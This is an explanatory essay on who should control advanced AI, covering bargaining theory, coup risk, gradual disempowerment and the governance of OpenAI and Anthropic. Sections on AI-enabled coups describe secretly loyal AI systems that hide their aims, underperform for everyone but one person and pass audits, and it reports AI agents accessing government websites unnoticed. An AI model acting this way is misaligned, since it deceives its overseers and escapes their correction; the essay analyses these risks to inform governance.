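# Who should hold the power that advanced AI gives: companies, governments or the public

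## The question and the two tests

AI governance is the study of the laws, institutions and agreements through which people try to steer artificial intelligence. One of its central problems is who should hold the power that advanced AI could bring, and there is no agreement on the answer. AI systems already write software, search for security flaws and carry out parts of scientific research. If they come to do much of the work that now needs people, whoever directs them may gain great economic, military and political power.

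Three answers come up repeatedly, and each has an obvious objection. The companies that build the systems could keep control of them, but nobody elected their executives. Governments could take control instead, but some are incompetent and some are abusive. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts almost six billion people living in countries without free and fair elections. Or developers could publish their systems for anyone to download, but then people who want to do harm could use them too. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls the three fears Big Business, Big Government and Big Mob, according to CoinMarketCap's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration*.

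Few people fear companies, governments and the public equally, and some arguments amount to a ranking. Worstall, in *Would you prefer the money-crazed or the power-mad?*, written for the free-market Adam Smith Institute, would rather see profit-seekers hold the power than rulers. He argues that a man who wants sports cars and a second yacht will eventually have enough of them, while a man who wants to run other people's lives will never be satisfied. But a profit-seeker may also become a ruler. 80,000 Hours describes ways in which a company with a large enough lead in AI could become so rich that it influences or bypasses the institutions meant to restrain it.

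Rejecting all three candidates would not settle who holds the power, because the systems would still be on somebody's computers and somebody would still decide what to run on them. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, describes a similar situation in practice, in which company leaders say that only government can slow them down, the government replies that the market will set the pace, and both point to a race with China. Meanwhile, the companies make most of the decisions.

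The most consistent way to refuse anyone this power is to stop everyone from building the technology. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for such a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in virtually every field. A ban would still give power to governments, which would have to find and stop violators. A ban on future systems would also leave today's systems with their current owners.

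So the useful approach is to compare the ways people could divide this power and ask whether any of them could both last and deserve trust.

### Stable and trustworthy

A **holder** is a person or body that can decide how to use advanced AI systems: a company's leadership, a government, or members of the public. A **frontier model** is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so the label moves to newer models every few months. A model's **weights** are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. When a developer releases **open weights**, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and modify it, and the developer can't recall the copies. With a **closed model**, the developer keeps the weights and sells access to the results.

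An arrangement is **stable** if no holder or group of holders can profitably overturn it, and if it survives shocks and changes of leader. It is **trustworthy** if the people it affects have good reason to expect competent, lawful and correctable use of power, even when a bad person holds office. Admiring a particular chief executive or president is therefore not a reason to trust the arrangement, because someone else will eventually be in charge.

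A regime can have one of the two properties without the other. If a dictator's army, police and tax base all consisted of AI systems that obeyed him, his regime might last far longer than past ones, as 80,000 Hours explains. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force, because the regime would need neither human workers nor human soldiers. It could also survive the dictator's death, because the systems could go on applying his values. If it covered the whole world, there would be no foreign rival to bring it down. Such a regime would be very stable, but nobody living under it could rely on anything except the ruler's goodwill. 80,000 Hours allows that a ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to jail or torture dissidents, but if he did it anyway, they would have no remedy.

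In the opposite case, the leading AI companies sign a pact in good faith. Outside inspectors see everything, a public body can order changes, and the companies make them. While the pact lasts, the inspectors would catch even a dishonest executive, so people have decent grounds for trust. But membership is voluntary, and a company that falls behind or suspects a rival of cheating may gain by leaving. Once it leaves, the others have less reason to stay.

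A real pact exists, but it is weaker than the imaginary one. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House's account of a meeting on 3 December, which set dates for the companies. Each is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates are some progress, but Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that each company's own board is in charge of its audits, and that the accord gives no government body the job of reading the results or punishing a breach. A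 company that leaves faces no set penalty, and outsiders have limited means of knowing whether those that stay are complying.

The two tests can also conflict. Whatever makes an arrangement hard to overturn may also make it hard to correct, so a society that locks in a good system may lock in its mistakes too. The definitions leave some room to pass both tests, because correcting an arrangement from inside doesn't count as overturning it. An arrangement needs to let voters correct it, for example by replacing a government through an election, and to prevent a general from overturning it by cancelling the election.

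### Custody, authority and four kinds of power

"Controlling" an AI system can mean several things. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They distinguish the entity that sets the goals from the system it deploys to achieve them. They also treat control as relative to who has it and at what level. For example, a company may fully control how its chatbot answers questions but have no control over whether the electricity stays on.

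The difference between custody and authority also matters for dividing power. **Custody** is physical possession of AI systems and the chips that run them, while **authority** is the right to decide how to use them. A bank has custody of the contents of a safe-deposit box but no authority over them. This rarely worries anyone, because the law protects the customer.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how far custody and authority can separate in AI. It rents much of its computing. According to the news report *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the company's cloud commitments for the next seven to ten years come to about $114.5 billion at Google, at least $110 billion at Amazon and $44.9 billion at Microsoft. Other firms therefore have custody of many of the chips that run Claude, and one of them, Google, sells a competing model. Authority stays with Anthropic but is divided within the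 company. An independent trust elects a majority of the board. A majority of the seven co-founders directs a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on key corporate matters, so any four of them who agree can outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters.

This gap can protect the public or endanger it. If one body has the machines and another has the right to give orders, neither can easily act alone, which is why many proposals for sharing control rely on some version of the split. But the body that gives the orders depends on the custodian's willingness to obey, and a custodian who stops obeying may be hard to remove. Open weights close the gap for each copy, because whoever downloads the model and has the chips to run it possesses it and in practice decides what to do with it, whatever the licence may forbid.

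"Power" is just as vague a word. In discussions of AI, it can mean at least four different things, and a holder can have one without the others.

Money is the most familiar form of this power. If AI systems replace workers, income moves from people who earn wages to people who own the systems. 80,000 Hours adds that if AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue, that government would lose one of its self-interested reasons to look after its citizens, which is that it now depends on their taxes.

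Force is the ability to compel others through armies, police or attacks on computer networks. States have most of it now, and they exercise it through large numbers of people who can refuse an order. A military made up of AI systems might contain no one who would refuse.

The third is influence over what people believe. People who depend on AI advisers to understand fast-moving events may absorb a slant in favour of the company that trained the advisers, even if nobody at the company intended it. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of the dynamics it describes and is unsure how strong it will be, since people may be hard to manipulate.

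The last kind is control over further AI research, which has no close historical parallel. **Recursive self-improvement** means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. If each generation of systems speeds up work on the next by enough, a developer a few months ahead could widen its lead faster than rivals could close it. The process might also stall, or rivals might start it soon enough to keep pace. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous concentrated control would be comes from uncertainty about which of these would happen, because a developer could use a research lead to gain any of the other three kinds of power.

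80,000 Hours illustrates the conversion with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The US government responds by merging American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. A few years later, the president wants to block a merger that would give Apex 60 percent of the computing power behind US AI systems. The council presents economic models in which blocking it leads to collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal fails. Apex's research lead gave it enough influence over what the officials believed to prevail without military force.

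The story shows why a remedy for one kind of power can leave another in place. A tax that shared AI profits among all citizens would spread the money but leave the council's advisers with as much power as before. The story is stylised, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a situation is.

### Who holds what in late 2026

A handful of American developers are at the frontier. Within ten days in November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists all of them as closed. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of its new model with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it has verified and to some business customers. A private company therefore already decides who may use certain dangerous capabilities.

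No single developer is clearly ahead of the rest. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of economically valuable work such as chip design and finance. But models from Google, Meta and Anthropic filled the top ten of a general ranking by users' blind votes at the end of November, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The best Chinese model came 22nd, though Alibaba's newest came ninth in the separate ranking for building web interfaces. These votes measure what users like, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months on general capability.

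Members of the public can therefore use a great deal of AI but have authority over very little of it. They can pay for the newest models under terms the developers set, or run older ones as they choose. Since 19 November they can also buy shares in Anthropic, the first frontier developer to list on a stock exchange. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) reports that the company expected up to a fifth of the shares on offer to go to small investors. Because of the co-founders' 50.1 percent, those investors have a claim on the profits but hardly any say in how the company is run.

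Governments both buy from these companies and regulate them. In the United States, the government's role as regulator has grown since October, at least on paper. On 4 October, the president put his director of national intelligence in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. A month later, the Department of Justice announced its own task force. In *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the law firm Bracewell describes its job as coordinating prosecutions and protecting America's lead in AI against misuse by foreign states and criminals, and thinks its effect remains to be seen. Neither body has taken authority over frontier models away from the companies. For now, the companies have the research, a fast-growing income and products that reach a large audience every day. The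 state can use force and pass laws, though it has used its power to legislate sparingly.

### What the question assumes

Asking who should hold this power makes sense only if AI systems largely do what their controllers want. A system that reliably pursues other goals is *misaligned*. If the most capable systems were badly misaligned, the choice between executives, officials and the public would matter much less, because none of them would be deciding what the systems did.

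The assumption is not safe. According to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed in September that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission without the company noticing. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him rejecting any "handover" of society to it. The blogger thezvi doubts that the industry has another plan. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he writes that every alternative to a handover he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. Chin and colleagues argue that humans can also lose control without any machine gaining it, if AI badly disrupts the systems that people rely on.

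The choice of holder still matters somewhat, because the holder decides how much to test a system before putting it to work and when to switch it off. Some safeguards also protect against both dangers. For example, 80,000 Hours notes that auditing a model's goals makes tampering harder for either a person or another AI system. Doubts about alignment might even deter someone from trying to seize power with an army of AI systems, since the army might turn on them.

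## What keeps a division of power in place, and what AI changes

A constitution can give a court the last word over a president, but only the president commands soldiers. He obeys the court partly because he depends on people who might refuse to help him break the rules. Citizens may also act together to punish him, and he and his rivals usually do better by making a deal than by fighting. Most of the research on these three restraints is older than today's AI. Advanced AI could weaken all of them, though how much and how soon is uncertain.

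### Helpers who can refuse

Every ruler depends on other people to arrest his opponents, collect taxes and guard the palace. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) builds a theory of politics on this dependence. The *selectorate* is everyone who has some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps him in office. He loses power if members of the coalition defect to a rival and he can't quickly replace them.

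These groups vary widely in size. The selectorate that chose the next king of England in 1199 consisted of 197 barons and the pope. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues put Bill Clinton's winning coalition in 1992 at about 43 percent of voters. King Leopold's coalition in the Congo was the Force Publique, a small group that helped him strip the country of its wealth.

The size of a ruler's coalition affects how he buys loyalty. If he needs only a few supporters, he can make each of them rich, for example by letting them take bribes or ignore the law. If he needs millions, dividing the money among them would give each very little, so even a selfish ruler does better by providing things that benefit everyone, such as schools, public health and secure property rights.

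A small coalition also makes defection risky. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) presents a formal version of the theory, in which a person's chance of a lasting place in a new ruler's coalition is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters and can choose them from a million people, a supporter who helps overthrow him has a one in 1,000 chance of keeping his privileges. In a democracy the chance is about one half. This helps explain why an autocrat's supporters often stay loyal while he ruins the country.

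If AI systems did the work of the soldiers, police and officials in a winning coalition, the ruler would have fewer people to satisfy and less reason to provide anything to the public. The ruler would still need the support of whoever could switch the systems off or give them different orders, so the coalition might shrink to a few engineers and security officers.

The number of people needed to carry out a seizure of power can greatly affect its chance of success. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that it needs 20 people to follow orders and that a single refusal would stop it. If each person independently refuses with probability 0.1, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If AI systems take over the work of 18 of them, only two people have to comply, and the chance rises to 0.9², or 81 percent, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before.

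This result depends heavily on the assumption that one refusal would stop the plot. If the plot could survive two refusals, it would already have a 68 percent chance of success with 20 human helpers, and replacing them with AI would add much less.

The assumption that people decide independently is also a strong one. Singh's *Seizing Power* studies 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and treats them as coordination games, in which each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing (Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Soldiers want to be on the winning side, whether they expect the coup to succeed or fail. Plotters therefore try to convince the army that nearly everyone has already joined them, and some have done so by seizing the main radio station. Singh calls this bluff "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.

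If people's decisions were perfectly linked, all 20 helpers would comply or none would. The plot would then have a 90 percent chance of success whether it needed 20 people or two, so using AI to reduce the number of helpers would not improve its chances. In real coups, decisions are partly linked. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that loyalty mattered more than coordination in Singh's own account of a 1967 attempt in Ghana. The plotters controlled the messages, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them anyway. If some people refuse regardless of what they think others will do, a plot that needs many helpers is more likely to encounter one of them.

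AI systems would be much less independent of one another than people are. In an army made up of copies of one model, all the copies would probably respond in the same way to the same order in the same circumstances. If the developer had reliably trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, every copy would refuse them, which no one can expect of a group of human officers. But if somebody had trained the model to obey him, every copy might carry out his unlawful orders.

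### Citizens who punish together

Even a ruler with a loyal staff may fear the public. A million people who stop work and fill the streets can bring down a government, but a hundred will probably go to prison, so each person has to know whether the others will act. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) therefore treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Coordination is hard because citizens have different interests and don't all suffer the same abuses. A ruler can exploit this by robbing one group and sharing the proceeds with another. Weingast argues that democracy is stable only when its limits on officials are *self-enforcing*, meaning that officials respect them out of self-interest.

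Written rules can help citizens coordinate. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe a legal order with no central enforcer, in which ordinary people punish offenders by refusing to cooperate with them or by damaging their reputations. For this to work, people need a shared standard of what deserves punishment, and some institution has to state it. In their model, such an order holds only if the rules have qualities such as clarity, stability and openness.

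If the law sets an election date and the day passes without a vote, everybody knows that the government has broken the rule, and everybody knows that the others know. A vague promise doesn't have this effect. The signatories of the White House accord say only that they "will aim" to have an independent review, so there may be no moment at which the public can agree that they have broken their word.

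General disapproval of coups isn't enough to stop one either. Good Authority's reviewer once called a coup in Lesotho unlikely because a large majority of its citizens rejected military rule. After an exchange with Singh, the reviewer accepted that people's earlier opinions don't predict whether they will support a coup when one happens.

AI could leave citizens with less to withhold, since a strike has little force against a government that can do without workers. It could also make it easier to identify organisers and remove their messages before a protest forms.

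Citizens and courts will have AI too, which would make breaches easier to notice and prove. A local journalist could use it to read thousands of government contracts, a person without money for a lawyer could use it to prepare a case, and judges might get through their backlogs. It would be less useful against a ruler who doesn't care what anyone can prove, because somebody still has to enforce a court's judgment. The benefit also depends on who controls the AI systems that citizens consult, since systems that give each group a different account of events could make it harder for people to agree.

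### Rivals who prefer a deal

A division of power can also last because the parties would lose too much by fighting over it. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argues that because war is costly, under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders still fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to bluff, or they may be unable to promise convincingly that they will keep to the deal.

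The second difficulty is a **commitment problem**, in which a bargain fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep it. The side that is losing ground may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack. This can lead to war even when both sides understand each other's motives perfectly.

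Fearon gives the example of 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger, so there was little point in making it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

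Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states. In each case, the parties are dividing a stream of benefits, they cannot bind themselves to future shares, and either can use force to lock in a share, though doing so destroys part of the total. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the *bargaining surplus*, which is what is left of the total after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting.

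In a second invented example, two sides share a prize that yields 1 in every period. Both value a gain in the next period at 0.9 times the same gain now (the discount factor), so the whole stream is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 today. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the fight permanently destroys a fifth of the prize and leaves a stream worth 8. One side is in decline. It would win a fight now with probability 0.6, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 to it.

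The rising side makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, as in Fearon's model. In the current period, it can offer at most the entire prize of 1. From the next period on, it will offer only what the declining side could then get by fighting, because it has no reason to offer more. For the declining side, peace is therefore worth at most 1 plus 0.9 times the value of fighting in the next period.

| Declining side's chance of winning next period | Most that peace can give it | Value of fighting now | Result |
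|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96 | 4.8 | Peace holds |
| 0.50 | 1 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.60 | 4.8 | Peace fails |
| 0.30 | 1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.16 | 4.8 | Peace fails |

The dividing line is at about 0.53, so a sudden loss of eight percentage points is enough to start a fight. But if the chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in five equal steps, one per period, the rising side can avoid a fight throughout by giving the declining side 0.91 of the prize in the first period, a smaller share in each period after that, and only 0.24 once the shift is over. A slow shift can therefore be peaceful and still leave the declining side with about a quarter of what it had at the start.

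The numbers also depend on who makes the offers. If the declining side made them, it would keep whatever the two sides saved by not fighting, and peace would be worth up to 4.96 to it even after the sudden fall to 0.3. Peace would then fail only if the fall went below about 0.28. A party that is losing power is safer if the rules let it set the agenda, as long as the rules survive.

A large advantage from striking first can have the same effect as a sudden shift in power. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. In Powell's version, a side that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the opponent. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, no split can satisfy both sides if striking first rather than second raises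 a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that advantages this large have been common. An AI system that could disable a rival's data centres without warning might create such an advantage.

Much the same applies inside a country. In *Constitution or Conflict?*, Grossman (2002) asks when groups can design a constitution that enforces itself. One condition is that no party has a big advantage in civil conflict.

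### Whether leads grow

Recursive self-improvement could produce the sudden shift in power that breaks a bargain. Suppose a company's AI systems have begun to do most of its research. The government can still close its data centres, but officials expect that within a year the company will be too capable, or too important to the economy, for anyone to overrule. The chief executive promises to go on obeying the law. She may mean it, but the officials would have to rely on her successors to keep the promise too, so they have a reason to take over the company while they still can. The company can foresee this, which gives it a reason to hide its progress. If it does, the officials no longer know how strong it is, and both of Fearon's causes of conflict are present.

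The same reasoning applies between developers and between states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Fearon also describes how the rising side can give away or limit some of its new strength so that the other side has less reason to attack.

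The problem is more serious if a small lead in AI would grow into a large one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons to expect that it would. The cost of training keeps rising, so fewer organisations can afford to compete. The first developer to automate its research might widen its lead, and a government might merge the leading projects for security. The leader could then use its position to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or even sabotage them.

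In public comparisons, no developer had pulled far ahead by late 2026, and even open-weight models were only about four months behind. This counts against the claim that one developer already has a commanding lead, but the comparisons cover only models that people outside the companies can test. Forethought notes that developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and that in April 2025 no rule required them to disclose what those models could do. Public rankings would also miss the most important lead if a developer chose to keep its most dangerous capabilities to itself.

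If AI research speeds up, a four-month lead may also come to represent a larger gap in capability. Suppose that two developers are four months apart and that each one's research speeds up threefold when it reaches a certain level. By the time the follower reaches that level, the leader has made as much progress beyond it as would have taken a year at the old pace. Both then move at the new speed, so the follower remains four months behind, but the gap in capability has tripled. That gap would keep widening if research kept accelerating as the systems improved, though the follower could catch up if research slowed down again.

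So it isn't enough for the argument that AI does a large share of the research, because the remaining human work limits how much research can speed up. If AI did half of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the other half, research would at most double in speed. To make it ten times faster, AI would have to do nine tenths of the work. Chips and electricity may also be limits, because researchers have to train a model to test a new idea, and better ideas don't add computing capacity. A research lead could still grow quickly, but it is too early to expect that.

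### Coups with few accomplices

An **AI-enabled coup** is a seizure of power by one person or a small group who use AI in place of the human helpers they would once have needed. Forethought thinks company executives, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt one, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. Its analysis concerns AI systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer networks. Forethought identifies three things that would make a coup easier, all of which would need AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025.

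An AI workforce could become openly loyal to a single leader without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots would carry out the head of state's illegal orders.

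Such a choice could look reasonable to officials at the time, since the head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces. Designers would also find it hard to specify what a military robot should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law requires. Robots that refuse orders too readily may not fight when they should.

A **secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve someone other than its apparent operator. In Forethought's scenario for how it might spread, a chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that obey him, and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to the next. Eventually the armed forces buy a system descended from these, which passes their tests and waits for his instructions.

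Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until they have a chance to act on them. But as of April 2025, Forethought judged this kind of deception basic and easy to discover. Building it into a major model would also have taken so much technical work that other employees would probably have noticed. If research were automated, those employees would no longer be there to notice. Detection might also improve, but auditors could still miss the deception if they had weaker AI than the company or too little access to the model and its training data.

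Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Today many employees can use their company's best models, and the public gets a restricted version some months later. As the models become more dangerous, companies may limit access even among their own staff, and a chief executive or head of state may demand an exemption. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if such systems needed no more computation than a human brain. Someone with sole access could use them to search for weaknesses in military networks, design new weapons or look for loopholes in a constitution.

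The three conditions reinforce one another. Systems that openly obey an executive can build secret loyalties into their successors. Secretly loyal systems can perform badly for everyone except the person they serve, which gives that person exclusive access to their full abilities.

One objection is that armies may be slow to adopt AI. They take many years to replace their equipment, and software alone can't occupy a parliament building. Forethought accepts that robots would need major technical advances to do everything a soldier does. But it argues that competition could make armies adopt the technology faster, and it cites a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to less than $1 once factories produce them at scale. It also points out that a plotter doesn't need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

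Partial automation would make a coup easier, but the plotters would still depend on people unless the machines could beat everyone who might oppose them. A few battalions can be enough for a coup if the rest of the army stands aside, and Singh's work suggests that soldiers stand aside when they believe the outcome is settled. A ruler with a few thousand robots and a largely human army would still have to persuade the humans not to resist, or defeat them.

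Close competition between developers also offers some protection. If several companies have systems of similar strength, one of them may find a secret loyalty in another's system, and a government can compare the advice it receives. Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher with a single leading project. Competition does less to stop a head of state from buying loyal systems from whichever company will supply them, though audits, procurement rules and wider sharing of capabilities could help.

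### The slower route

Ordinary people could also lose their power without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, buy, vote and fight. If AI gradually takes over those roles, these institutions may come to serve people less well, even if nobody is trying to dominate anyone and each company replaces its staff only to keep up with its competitors.

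Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with plenty of oil or minerals to be badly governed. A government funded by oil doesn't need a healthy and educated workforce to pay its bills, and a government funded by AI profits might not either.

There is evidence for the older half of this comparison. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, a government can tax its citizens, who produce more when they are healthy, well informed and free to move about. It may also have revenue that needs little work from them, such as oil income or foreign aid. Free speech and freedom of assembly make citizens more productive, but also make revolts easier to organise. A ruler who depends on taxes therefore loses revenue by suppressing these freedoms, while one with enough oil can suppress them and still pay his supporters.

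Their statistical tests fit the model. When governments with plenty of such unearned revenue faced the threat of revolution, they tended to cut public goods, and the chance of their countries becoming more authoritarian rose. Governments without it tended to provide more public goods and to democratise.

Whether AI would have the same effect as oil is less certain. Oil brings in money without many educated workers, whereas an AI industry currently depends on highly skilled staff and on customers with their own incomes. Even oil does not always lead to the resource curse. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. AI adoption may also be slow, and people may still prefer human teachers, nurses and judges, in which case many workers would keep some bargaining power.

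Political influence doesn't come only from work. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work but receive a large share of public spending, because they vote in great numbers. Votes have this effect only while officials count them honestly and the losers leave office. Officials who tried to ignore an election today would face strikes and disobedient soldiers. If people lose their economic importance, their votes might still carry weight for decades, or that weight might prove to have depended on their economic importance.

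Without a coup, people may also have no obvious moment to resist. In the bargaining example, the declining side never had a reason to fight as long as it lost power in small steps. Workers might likewise accept each round of automation in return for lower prices or a public payment, and end up depending on payments they could no longer defend. One response is to establish a legal right to a share of the wealth now, while most people still have something to withhold. But future governments would have to keep that promise after the people who won it had lost much of their bargaining power.

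## Control by company executives

An executive who wanted to misuse a frontier model today would still need colleagues to help, or at least to ignore it. Whether anyone could stop the misuse depends on who makes each decision about the model and who can overrule the chief executive. These rules differ widely between companies, and some are only a few months old.

### From training to release

A developer decides whether to train a model, how to use it internally, whether to release it, and what it will do for whom. Release gets the most formal scrutiny. At OpenAI, staff test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or someone he appoints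 then decides whether to release the model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, can still halt the release.

The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions had also delayed other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, finds the testimony encouraging, particularly because Kolter said nobody had resisted. But it notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in.

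*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, elects most of Anthropic's directors but has no authority over daily management or strategy under the share prospectus. The trust does, however, have a right to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

Before a company releases a model, its chief executive could ask for a copy without safeguards, or tell engineers to change whose instructions the model puts first. The engineers would know about it, and today they are probably the main obstacle to such requests. A committee of part-time directors would find out only if somebody told them.

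### Who can overrule the chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. The nonprofit kept control under a memorandum the company signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The nonprofit also received a stake in the company, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* valued at $130 billion.

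JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists the main terms. The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the company's directors, and the company must notify Delaware's attorney general before any major change in governance. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. Delaware's attorney general said in Delaware News (2025) that the structure "requires primacy for safety and security".

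These powers are strong on paper, but the two boards have almost the same members. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who was not also on the company's board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on both. The agreements required a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, but with about a month left, OpenAI had not named one. It had added two people to both boards, both of whom ran businesses that were prominent OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

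Anthropic's trust has a separate membership of trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and elect their own successors. They can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they can replace the directors they chose with directors who would dismiss him.

In early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats on Anthropic's seven-member board had been vacant since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The vacancy left the trust without a majority, with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. As chief executive, Amodei had the casting vote in a tie, so the trust's directors could have lost to management on a question such as whether to delay a model.

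In the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members come from global health, national security policy, central banking and physics.

The founders' special share also limits Amodei, because he needs the support of three of the other founders to direct it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust would then be the strongest body in the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would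 from that point serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

Meta has nothing comparable. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of the company, but his shares carry extra votes that give him about three fifths of the total, so he can replace any director who opposes him. Musk controls xAI, the maker of the Grok models, through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. He therefore directs an AI developer, the social network X and a satellite network that armies use. He has some influence over what people believe and over the use of force, as well as money and a frontier research programme.

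### What share sales change

Anthropic's founders gained new protection for their power when the company sold shares to the public. Before the sale, common shareholders elected two directors and preferred shareholders elected one. Now the founders' share decides the election for every seat that the trust does not fill, however many new shares the company issues.

Nasdaq also exempts a "controlled company" from some of its safeguards, including the rule that an independent committee must nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

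Companies with more than one class of share have become common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of American companies that went public in 2025 had this structure, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes also beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These returns are a fair argument for investors who want founders to think long-term, but they don't measure the effects on people who bear the risks of a product without owning the shares.

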